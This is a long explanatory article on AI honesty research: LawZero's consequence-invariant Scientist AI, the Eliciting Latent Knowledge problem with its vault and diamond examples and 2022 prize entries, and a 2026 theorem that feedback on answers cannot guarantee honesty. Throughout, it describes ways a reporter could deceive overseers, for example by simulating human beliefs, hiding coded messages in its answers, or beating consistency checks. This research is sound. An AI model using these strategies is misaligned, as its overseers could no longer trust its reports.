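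Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that nearly all text outside mathematics and the sciences consists of communication acts, so a network might get little training on unattributed statements. They reply that the latent variable added to each claim provides that training in every field. But even with ample training, the network could attach the wrong meaning to these statements. Bengio and colleagues accept that both assumptions need testing. They suggest asking about the same claim with and without attribution, rewording and translating it, and checking that the answers are consistent with those for claims that contradict it or follow from it. They would also test the network on subjects where its training data contains mostly second-hand claims, and inspect the statements that the Explainer proposes. Such tests can expose a predictor that repeats popular errors if the testers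 can recognise those errors.

### What training may not reward

Besides contextualising the data the network learns from, developers must make its training consequence-invariant, which means that training must never favour a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects have happened or are only expected. This rule covers the loss, the update procedure and the choice among saved versions of the network. It forbids both training on users' approval and using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives rewards for the results. Developers also may not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came closest to later events.

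Although accuracy is the aim, the last ban is needed because selecting predictors on how their released forecasts turned out could favour one that influences events to match its forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to forecast the result. He can make sure that he is right by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. A dataset fixed in advance prevents this, because no forecast can alter it.

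Under consequence-invariance, the predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises a forecast for differing from the posterior, regardless of what results from it. Suppose the 47% estimate makes the guardrail block the agent's commands, and the diamond stays safe. The developers can add this episode to a later predictor's dataset as an ordinary record. They must not reward the current predictor for saving the diamond, because even a preference for good outcomes would give it a reason to adjust its answers.

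The rule applies to people as well as software, because Bengio and colleagues exclude any process in which the results of deployment influence which predictors are selected in future. A company would break the rule if it discarded a predictor because customers disliked its answers, then retrained until they were satisfied.

One construction they suggest splits the loss in two. The first part trains the network to explain the past records. The second trains it to forecast the future from those explanations, with a block in the software that stops forecast errors from changing the explanations. For this to work, the same causal laws must govern the past and the future, which they also require. They have not yet shown that the construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

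### Steering a random walk

The formal definition uses symmetries, which are relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past and all probabilities under the prior unchanged. One example is swapping heads and tails in a future toss of a fair coin. A training process is consequence-invariant if these relabellings don't change how it treats predictors. A process that gave a bonus for causing heads would fail, because the swap would turn it into a bonus for causing tails. The exact posterior passes the corresponding test for predictors because it depends only on the prior and the dataset, which the relabellings don't change.

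Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability of a step to the right. If the announced probability is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore perfectly accurate, so rewarding accuracy alone would not prevent the predictor from choosing forecasts that steer the marker.

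Left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them alike. If the marker is at position z, this means

P(right at z) = 1 − P(right at −z)

If the predictor outputs 75% at position 3, it must output 25% at position −3. To bring the marker to position 5 from anywhere on the line, it would have to favour moving right at both 3 and −3, which this symmetry rules out.

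The symmetry still allows some steering. A predictor can favour left at 3 and right at −3, which pulls the marker towards 0. It can also pull towards 5 on the positive side if it pulls equally hard towards −5 on the negative side. In a second version of the example, the positions form a ring and the starting point is chosen at random after the predictor's release. All positions are then equivalent, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards any particular one.

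So the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has, and on whether the predictor's queries can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Outcomes that matter are seldom symmetric. For example, a diamond's being stolen and its staying safe have different probabilities, and swapping them would also mean changing the thief's movements, the insurance claim and much else. The formal condition therefore gives little direct assurance about theft.

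The equation also applies only to predictors that are consequence-invariant, whereas the proposal requires consequence invariance of the training process. A half-trained network can violate the equation by making larger errors on one side than on the other. Bengio and colleagues say that the formal requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain-language rule needs more work. For now, the plain-language rule is easier to apply because developers can inspect their training code for rewards that depend on consequences.

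### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a predictor with no stake in the result needs a way to answer when its answer will affect events. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that accounts for it may gain a reason to choose self-fulfilling answers. They solve this by asking separately, for each possible answer, how probable the event would be if the system announced that answer.

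Suppose the event is the failure of a bank, and the system publishes its forecasts. Normally it would announce a 90% risk only if it had evidence of bad loans, so somebody who saw that figure could infer that the loans were bad. In the hypothetical question, the figure is imposed regardless of the evidence. It may cause depositors to panic, but it is not evidence about loans the bank has already made. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that an imposed answer change only the predictor's beliefs about the future.

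Now suppose that depositors stay calm if the announced risk is 10% or less, and that the real risk is then 2%. Any higher figure starts a run on the bank and raises the risk to 90%. Announcing either 2% or 90% would therefore be accurate. The predictor works out what would follow from each answer, and the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the predictor, chooses which one to release. The scaffold must follow explicit rules that people can audit. Under the 2026 proposal, such a rule may prefer the answer with the lower risk of harm, which here is 2%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could instead choose without considering consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least about the future.

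The first kind of rule does steer the world, since it keeps the bank open. But unlike with the footballer, people wrote the preference down and can change it.

Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once announced. Suppose a forecast above 50% that burglars will enter the vault makes the owner hire guards, which cuts the risk to 10%, while a forecast of 50% or lower leaves it at 80%. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the forecast with roughly the smallest gap between it and the resulting risk. Here that forecast is 50%, and announcing it would leave the real risk at 80%. In a case like this, it would be better to withhold the forecast or explain the problem to the owner.

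The method also relies on good answers to questions about announcements the system may never make. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting such answers an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect results, and adding those results to the training data.

### Goals that arise anyway

A network might still develop a goal that nobody rewarded. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this is unlikely at the start of training, because pursuing a coherent goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, which random initial settings are unlikely to produce. The exact posterior, which is the target of training, has no goal either. The risk is that the network acquires one during training. If no training signal favours a goal, one would have to arise by accident, and Bengio and colleagues use this idea to bound the probability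 of ending up with a dangerous predictor.

Contextualisation should remove another source of goals. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. The contextualised dataset presents a threat or a lie as something a particular person wrote, and the predictor has to explain it rather than continue it.

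These are reasons to expect fewer accidental goals, but they do not rule them out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training could still favour dangerous predictors indirectly, if being dangerous correlated with something that training rewards, such as coherence or a good fit to the data. Their argument depends on this correlation being weak, which would have to be tested empirically in large networks.

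### The code around the predictor

A useful system may have to search databases, run programs or plan experiments, and a predictor surrounded by code that does these things may amount to an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but they want any goals to be written in code that people can read and audit.

The proposal also allows tool use, such as a search or calculation, only when it helps answer the current question more accurately. Any documents retrieved must be contextualised before they reach the predictor. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its training must reward it for improving the predictor's accuracy, not for its effects on the world.

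Written rules make a scaffold easier to inspect, but they don't reveal the goals of an agent the scaffold calls. Simple rules can also have unexpected results when a program applies them thousands of times. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

Somebody also has to decide when more evidence is worth collecting. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages over them and has no incentive to run the experiment that would tell them apart. In the vault example, the predictor would report high uncertainty about the camera, and it would be up to the owner to have the camera tested.

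### The state of construction

Contextualisation has to sort records reliably. If the software recorded the brochure's sentence as a measurement, the predictor would treat the sentence as true, and the researcher's report could no longer lower its probability. The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no algorithm. Bengio and colleagues propose treating uncertain records cautiously and checking data quality, but they do not rule out attacks on the contextualising software.

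They also plan to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned from uncontextualised text. Nobody has yet prepared contextualised data at the necessary scale. They argue that, in principle, the predictor loses no predictive ability by training on this data, because the rewritten text keeps all the original information. One could recover an ordinary language model's forecasts by asking the predictor how probable each next word is. They have not tested whether a predictor trained this way would match a language model that used the same data and computing power. As a cheaper experiment, they suggest retraining an existing model on contextualised data to see whether its safety and reasoning improve.

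Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to evaluate each component at increasing scale. LawZero has also published research on existing language models. In one study, researchers examined whether these models can detect dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and random noise added to their internal activations. Developers have used dropout during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the difference to distinguish training from use. This matters for any plan that relies on training, because a model that recognised training could behave differently afterwards.

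Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, and it grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. By later that year it had raised more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit reported the full sum as secured, but LawZero's announcement gives it as a maximum. Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to use the money for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

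## Why a predictor may not report what it knows

A guard's predictor may forecast that a plan will lose the diamond and still answer that the diamond will be safe. Christiano and colleagues explained in 2021 how this could happen even if the predictor's forecasts are accurate. People can train a model only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a model that reports the truth and a model that reports what people believe give the same answers.

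### Two reporters with the same answers

Christiano and colleagues start with a predictor that first infers what is happening in the vault and then generates footage from that inference. They attach the reporter to the first stage so that it can use the inference to answer questions.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so its plans are easy to follow and any tampering is blatant. People watch and answer "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. They hope it will then also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. This seems plausible because the predictor has already computed what happened, and the reporter may only need to put it into words.

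However, at least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right. A direct translator answers with what the predictor represents as true. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
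|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A burglar takes it and clumsily holds a photograph in front of the lens | Photograph and a hand | No | No | Yes |
| A burglar swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames | Diamond | No | Yes | No |
| A burglar takes it while the camera replays old footage | Diamond | No | Yes | No |
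| It stays, but a hacked camera shows an empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |

The two reporters agree in the first three rows, the only ones people can label correctly from what they see. In the other rows the evidence is misleading, and the human simulator gives the same wrong answer that people would.

Since neither reporter makes an error on the training data, the data cannot determine which one training will produce. A single labelling mistake would even favour the human simulator, which would reproduce the mistake, while the direct translator would lose marks for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are perfect, because the problem arises anyway. (In 2026 a theorem turned a version of this argument into a formal impossibility proof.)

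Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical language model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. If asked whether it is honest, the model would answer yes, just as an honest model would.

### Two networks of variables

To make the difference between the reporters exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. A variable can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on one wire. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as given, and calculates probabilities for all the other variables, including the rest of the footage.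 Some of those probabilities must reflect any tampering it predicts.

The human's network differs from the predictor's. It might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A direct translator would search these points for the diamond, then convert its coordinates into one of the human's categories. A human simulator would take only the actions and the footage from the predictor's network, and do the rest of its reasoning in the human's network.

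Write z for the predictor's internal state, a for the actions and v(z) for the footage that the predictor derives from its state. Then

direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(a, v(z))

where T translates the state into human terms and H is the conclusion a person would draw. If two states go with the same actions and produce the same footage, H must give them the same answer, even if the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. T can tell them apart.

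Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is likely to contain one tidy diagram. They argue that a method meant to work however a model reasons should also work in this simple case, and that real predictors probably do something similar in part of their reasoning. This is a good defence of using the simple case to rule methods out, but it is much less informative about which reporter training would find in an actual network.

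### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder may object that the situation is inconsistent, or that training would find the honest reporter after all. If the objection fails, the builder must propose another method.

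A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the right one. For example, it might correctly predict the visible effects of a theft but deny that the theft took place. Borderline questions don't count. If an AI assembled a strawberry from scratch, it wouldn't be a failure if the reporter couldn't say whether the result was really a strawberry. But if somebody swapped a chair for an identical one, it would be clearly wrong to say that the same chair had been there all along.

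### Better labels

The builder can try to find labels that human simulation would get wrong. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will notice nothing, so a reporter that imitates the observer will give the wrong answer.

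The breaker answers that the reporter could imitate a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would catch every trick that a human operator could play, but it would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The predictor knows that fact, so the direct translator would report the attack.

So the builder tries to expand human knowledge, using AI assistants that run experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain what they find. There are several proposals for training such assistants safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work and that the assistants report their results honestly.

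The remaining problem is that reaching the predictor's knowledge through explanations might take far more computing power than ordinary training, which finds whatever patterns predict well, whether or not anybody could explain them. Training a system to predict how a protein folds, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computing power than training the original predictor, since they expect strong incentives to build the unsafe version. Within that limit, the assistants may fail to teach people everything the predictor knows. A reporter that imitates the best-informed person the assistants could produce would then pass every test in training but miss any tampering that this person could not understand.

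A more speculative method, imitative generalisation, skips the explanations and searches directly for the change to a person's network that would most improve the person's predictions. The breaker replies that the best network for prediction may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted it might predict the footage very well but be unable to label anything else.

Most of the 2021 report is about ontology identification, which means matching the variables of an unfamiliar network to familiar things. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the code of a simulation one lives in. Writing that code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but someone who could watch it run might find the part that corresponds to a chair much sooner, and the match might then be obvious. The researchers could not say how people would recognise the right match in every case,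 and they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Much of the other difficulty concerns predictors that develop their own learning or goal-seeking procedures during training.

### Penalties on the reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, the way they compute their answers might. The builder can add a penalty to training, which then looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

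errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters make no errors, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

Penalising **complexity** may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small but the human simulator when it is large. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only has to encode how the predictor represents a few human concepts. But the human simulator stays the same size as predictors grow, while translation can become more complicated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10 million parameters to specify. If the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor, the penalty favours the translator. If it takes a billion for a much larger one, the penalty favours the human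 simulator.

**Computation time** gives the direct translator a better chance. It can reuse the predictor's work in locating the diamond, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the footage each time. But looking things up in a network of ten trillion variables may be slow, and the human simulator can be quicker if the training questions need only easy inferences. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, since both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they left this for future research.

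The builder can also penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's calculation it relies on. The predictor calculates the predicted footage last, and a human simulator seems to need that footage. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a painted screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber took the diamond. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out that the screen rips, because seeing the rip would change what a person believes. The penalty also covers the reporter's own calculations, so that the reporter can't avoid it by redoing the predictor's work.

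The breaker imagines a more careful robber. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. At this point the predictor has not yet determined whether he will steal it, but it has already determined that no one will believe a theft happened. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe can stop early and say that the diamond is safe.

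**Working with too many predictors** might also be a sign of a human simulator, which training could penalise. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce nonsense with any other predictor. A human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it should work with many predictors. But a dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This description can be short if a few simple rules specify the predictor, as the laws of physics describe a vast number of atoms.

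Inconsistency across cases is harder to hide. If two plans for the vault are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one gives people reason to suspect it. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter has to make each answer fit those it would give in many other cases, without knowing which cases the checkers will compare. This could be harder than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a reporter could still find a consistent false story easily, because the checks depend on what humans can notice, which doesn't improve as the predictor becomes more capable. They called this argument far from watertight.

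### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, invited the public to propose better solutions. *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win, a proposal had to get past all the counterexamples already listed, but it didn't have to solve ELK. The organisers then described a new counterexample to each main family of winning ideas.

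Several proposals that received only an honourable mention would have rewarded reporters for giving varied answers. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but the footage is the same, a direct translator gives different answers while a human simulator gives the same one, so rewarding variety ought to favour the direct translator.

A dishonest reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates seemingly random choices. Suppose a person who saw the footage would put the chance of a hidden swap at 20%. The reporter can scramble the digits of the predictor's state and answer "swapped" for one state in five. Its answers then vary even when the footage is identical, and in the long run they match the person's estimate. But they don't depend on whether the diamond is there, so if it is gone, the reporter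 will still say it is there four times out of five.

About half the winning entries tried to reward *useful* answers instead. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Scrambled answers would not help it much. But the reporter and the second AI could develop a code. For example, "Yes, it is" and "Yes, it's still there" mean the same to a person but could stand for different things to the two AIs. The better proposals allowed only a few answers and required them to be consistent with each other.

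Even then, a reporter could hide the code in its answers about facts that nobody can check. Twenty yes-or-no answers about the far side of the moon could pick out any of about a million messages. Leaving out irrelevant questions would stop this trick. But when tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant facts unsettled, including whether any tampering occurred, so the reporter might encode part of a message in the answer the owner needs. The Alignment Research Center awarded these proposals prizes because it treated such efficient coding as an extra pessimistic assumption.

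Sam Marks's winning idea was that small changes in the world should not cause sudden changes in the answers. Imagine a series of thefts in which a burglar puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. He takes one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft he needs about two thousandths of a second, so the whole movement fits between two frames. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts but denies the tenth, even though it is almost identical to the ninth. However, it is hard to measure how much has changed inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes. Penalising sudden changes could then count against the direct translator more than the human simulator.

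Abram Demski's winning proposal was to make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turned the reporter's "yes, the diamond is there" into a "no", let the predictor redo its later calculations, and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. For example, if the diamond were gone, the scale under the pedestal should show less weight. But a dishonest reporter could check one particular part of the predictor's state for signs of interference. If it found any, it would treat the change as a description of an imaginary situation and answer as a person would about that situation.

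Another group of winners wanted to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and to adapt the reporter a little at each step. Direct translation might be the simplest option for the first, simple predictor, and small changes might then be enough to preserve it. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model that learns to be honest early on will stay honest. The approach can fail when a predictor develops a completely new way of making predictions alongside its old one. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier than learning to translate it, and the reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

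Other winning proposals gave the reporter only part of the predictor's state, or a compressed version of it, in the hope that this would be enough to answer honestly but not to work out what people would believe. The counterexamples were again cases where working out what people would believe takes less information than working out the truth.

Another proposal was to train in a simulated vault, where the programmers always know where the diamond is. This would give correct labels even when the footage would fool everyone. But a predictor trained only in simulations would probably be worse than one trained on the real world, and a reporter that was honest in a simulation might not be honest outside it. If developers used a learned model to make the simulation more realistic, they would face ELK again with that model.

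Most of the submissions used approaches that had already been considered, and none produced a reporter that was honest in every case the organisers could imagine. The recurring obstacle was that, if human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a dishonest reporter can include some extra machinery for passing a new test and still be simpler and faster than an honest one.

### The guardrail's question

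Whether an action will cause harm is a latent variable, like whether the diamond is in the vault. A guardrail therefore has the same problem, because its verdict on an action depends on which kind of reporter it uses.

Suppose the agent proposes two plans, one that locks the doors and one that swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. The predictor represents the probability of losing the diamond as 0.001 for the first plan and 0.98 for the second. A direct translator would report these figures, and a guard with a limit of 0.05 would stop the swap. If a person who saw the footage would put the probability at 0.002 in both cases, a human simulator would report that figure for both plans, and the guard would allow both. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would block both, and no limit could separate them, because the guard receives the same number for each.

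Comparing each plan with doing nothing fails in the same way if doing nothing also leaves a diamond on the screen, because the reported risk doesn't rise. Looking for the most pessimistic plausible theory doesn't help either. That rule requires the probability, under each theory, that the diamond is gone, but a human simulator would give the probability that a person would think it was gone.

Harms to people raise the same difficulty. When a camera shows healthy, contented people, the usual explanation is that they are healthy and contented, but the camera might be pointing at a film, or the people might be actors or look-alikes. Christiano and colleagues require the AI only to make clear that the usual explanation is false. It doesn't have to explain how the deception was carried out, which might involve technology that humans have never heard of.

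Contextualisation separates "the diamond is gone" from "a person would say that the diamond is gone", so the Scientist AI is more than a reporter trained on human verdicts. But the network still has to learn what the first statement refers to. The Scientist AI's designers expect it to learn the intended meaning because that meaning is shorter to describe. By the argument about complexity, however, the intended meaning may take longer to describe than what a person would say, if the network's concepts are far enough from human ones. Writing hypotheses in ordinary language may keep its concepts closer to human ones, but nobody knows how close they would stay in a very capable predictor.

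### Is the worst case the right test?

Some critics think ELK is too far removed from real systems. *elk shaving*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a philosophical rabbit hole with ever more caveats. It also asks how trusting a model's answer about deception differs from trusting the model not to deceive anyone. That is a fair question for anyone who would accept a reporter's answers without knowing how it was trained, but it is a weaker objection to ELK, which is the search for a training method that would justify the trust.

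A related complaint is that one imagined failure is enough to reject a method, even though the method might work in every network people actually build. The counterexamples show that a dishonest reporter could fit the training data with a lower loss, but not that training would find it. Christiano and colleagues mention two common reasons for optimism. Honest answers to easy questions may carry over to hard ones, or people may need only weaker AI systems whose work they can still check, and those systems could then help solve the problem.

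They reply that a method that depends on humans keeping up with AI could fail soon after humans fall behind, perhaps with little warning. They can also try many methods on paper in the time it would take to test one on a real network. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

A method that fails in the worst case may still be useful for building a guard. Reporters should take little compute to train compared with the predictor, so a developer could train many of them in different ways and stop an action if any of them reported a theft. The Alignment Research Center thought that including even one direct translator in such a group would provide most of the benefit. But using many reporters would cause more false alarms, and it wouldn't help if every method produced a human simulator. Rare failures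 also matter more for a guard than for most systems, because the agent it checks may search for them.

Another objection is that ELK is one of two other problems. If the reporter is supposed to tell people the truth about the world, building it amounts to automating science. If it only has to report what the predictor believes, the task belongs to interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Training on human answers would then be a mistake, because it favours whatever interpretation of the predictor's internals makes those answers true. It would be better, on this view, to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who examine the internals directly.

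The worry about science applies only if the reporter has to know more than the predictor. ELK requires the reporter to convey only what the predictor knows, so an honest reporter may repeat the predictor's mistakes. The case for interpretability is stronger, and Christiano and colleagues list it among the ways ELK might turn out to be easy in practice. But an expert's interpretation of a network is also a human label. A reporter trained on such interpretations could learn to predict what an expert would conclude. It would then fail wherever the experts do, most likely on the parts of a predictor that least resemble human thought.

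ARC has since moved in this direction itself. In the post *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes a programme to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, and estimates about a 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

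## A proof that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

In June 2026 five researchers proved that people who train a system only by judging its answers cannot be certain it will be honest, even if every judgement is correct. Their theorem is about reporters that give identical answers in training. Each of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples showed how one family of methods could fail, but the theorem covers every method that meets its premises. A method that guarantees honesty would therefore have to violate at least one of those premises.

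### A weather reporter and a room without windows

Suppose developers want an AI weather reporter to say whether the sun is shining. They work in a windowless room and have only the reading from a thermometer on the roof. The reporter gets that reading and a satellite picture of the clouds.

The theorem describes such arrangements with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with three kinds of variable. Chance variables, such as the sunshine and the temperature, take their values with given probabilities. A decision variable is something the AI chooses, here its answer. A utility variable is the reward. In the example the arrows are:

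- sunshine → satellite picture → answer
- sunshine → thermometer → answer
- thermometer → reward
- answer → reward

No arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe. Suppose they assume the sun is shining whenever the thermometer reads above 20°C. They give the reporter a reward of 1 if its answer agrees with this assumption and 0 otherwise. If they had a window, they could add the missing arrow and reward true answers directly.

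The diagram supplies probabilities for everything except the answer. The reporter's policy, a rule for choosing an answer given its inputs, supplies those, and together they determine the expected reward. In the theorem, the reporter is an agent only in the sense that it gives an answer and receives a reward.

The diagram can also represent a change of circumstances. Suppose that in summer, sunny days are always above 20°C and overcast days are always below. In winter this link no longer holds, so the probabilities of the thermometer's readings change while the rest of the diagram stays the same. In the theorem, each such version of the world is a distribution. Developers can train on some distributions but can't produce or don't think of others.

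A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for choosing distributions and recording the reporter's answers and rewards, and an algorithm that takes an untrained reporter and these records and returns a trained reporter. The trained reporter is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it gets the highest possible expected reward on each of them. To solve ELK, a training strategy has to return a reporter that is robustly capable and answers honestly, including about variables hidden from the developers.

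### Two referees

In the formal version, an honest answer is the value the system considers most probable given what it has observed, whether or not that value is correct. To distinguish honesty from truthfulness, the definitions use one diagram for how the world works and another for how the system believes it works.

In the theorem's own illustration, a football referee has to decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they get one wrong and he repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee has perfect linesmen but believes that somebody has bribed them. He overrules a correct call, and he is honest too, because he says what he thinks. The first referee lacked information. The second had all the information he needed and a false model of where it came from. (If he had repeated the linesmen's call to keep the crowd quiet,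 he would have been truthful and dishonest.)

The definitions assume that both diagrams contain the same variables. If the developers ask about sunshine, the system has a variable for sunshine and links the question to it. This assumption leaves out the problem of matching an unfamiliar network's concepts to human ones, which took up most of the 2021 report on ELK. It strengthens the impossibility result, since training can fail to guarantee honesty even when the concepts already match, but it weakens the positive result, because real systems may not share our variables.

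### When correct feedback is enough

Suppose a video review that is never wrong checks each of a referee's calls after the match, and he earns a bonus for every correct one. His best policy is to make the call he thinks is most likely to be right. So correct feedback makes honesty optimal, even if the referee is sometimes wrong and nobody can read his thoughts.

Under two further conditions, the honest policies and the truthful ones are the same. First, whatever the system observes, one answer must be right with probability one. The linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet this condition, and the weather reporter meets it only if the satellite picture never leaves any doubt. Second, the system must be capable enough. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that a system which earns close to the best possible reward across a wide range of changes to its environment must have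 learned an approximately correct causal model of it. As the reward it misses out on shrinks, the error in its probabilities shrinks at least in proportion. Once that error is below one half, the system gives the right answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct.

Richens and Everitt's result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy differs between situations and the answer does not influence anything else that the reward depends on. The second condition excludes a forecaster whose reward depends on an outcome that its forecast can change.

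The feedback doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 70% chance of sunshine, and the developers press the wrong key on one label in ten, at random. The chance that the label reads "sunny" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, so "sunny" is still the better answer. The honest answer remains the better one as long as random errors affect fewer than half the labels.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. Suppose the developers add winter days to the training data and keep judging by the thermometer. On a bright, freezing day, the satellite picture shows a clear sky, but the developers' verdict will be "not sunny". A reporter that has learned how they judge gets more reward by agreeing with them. The same paper proves that if evaluators make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is dishonest. More capability doesn't help,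 because a more capable system predicts the mistakes better.

That proof takes its premise about the system's beliefs from the 2024 result, which requires good performance across a much wider range of situations than training may include. A reporter trained on only a few kinds of day could score perfectly by reading the thermometer and ignoring the satellite picture. Its answer on the freezing day would still be false, but it might have no contrary belief to elicit.

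Auctions similarly give people a reason to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works only because the auctioneer hands over the object. A system that answers questions after training usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to produce honesty that lasts when the rewards stop.

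### Full marks for the wrong reason

The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The developers with the thermometer are such evaluators if they train only in summer. The dishonest alternative is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. It works like the human simulator, except that the evaluator may also be a program or a team with AI assistants.

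| Day | Satellite picture | Thermometer | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator | Developers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright summer day | Clear | 27°C | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Overcast summer day | Cloud | 16°C | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Bright winter day | Clear | 2°C | Sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |

The proof takes five steps.

1. Write down two possible goals. One pays 1 for the answer that is most probable given everything the reporter observes. The other pays 1 for the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict.
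2. On every training distribution the verdict is correct, so both goals pay for the same answers. Any policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.
3. Now take a reporter that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere, in training and outside it. By step 2 it also earns full marks for honesty throughout training, so it is robustly capable there.
4. If the training strategy may return any robustly capable reporter, it may return this one.
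5. Somewhere outside training the evaluator's verdict is wrong. In that situation the reporter repeats the verdict, although its own model of the world gives a different answer.

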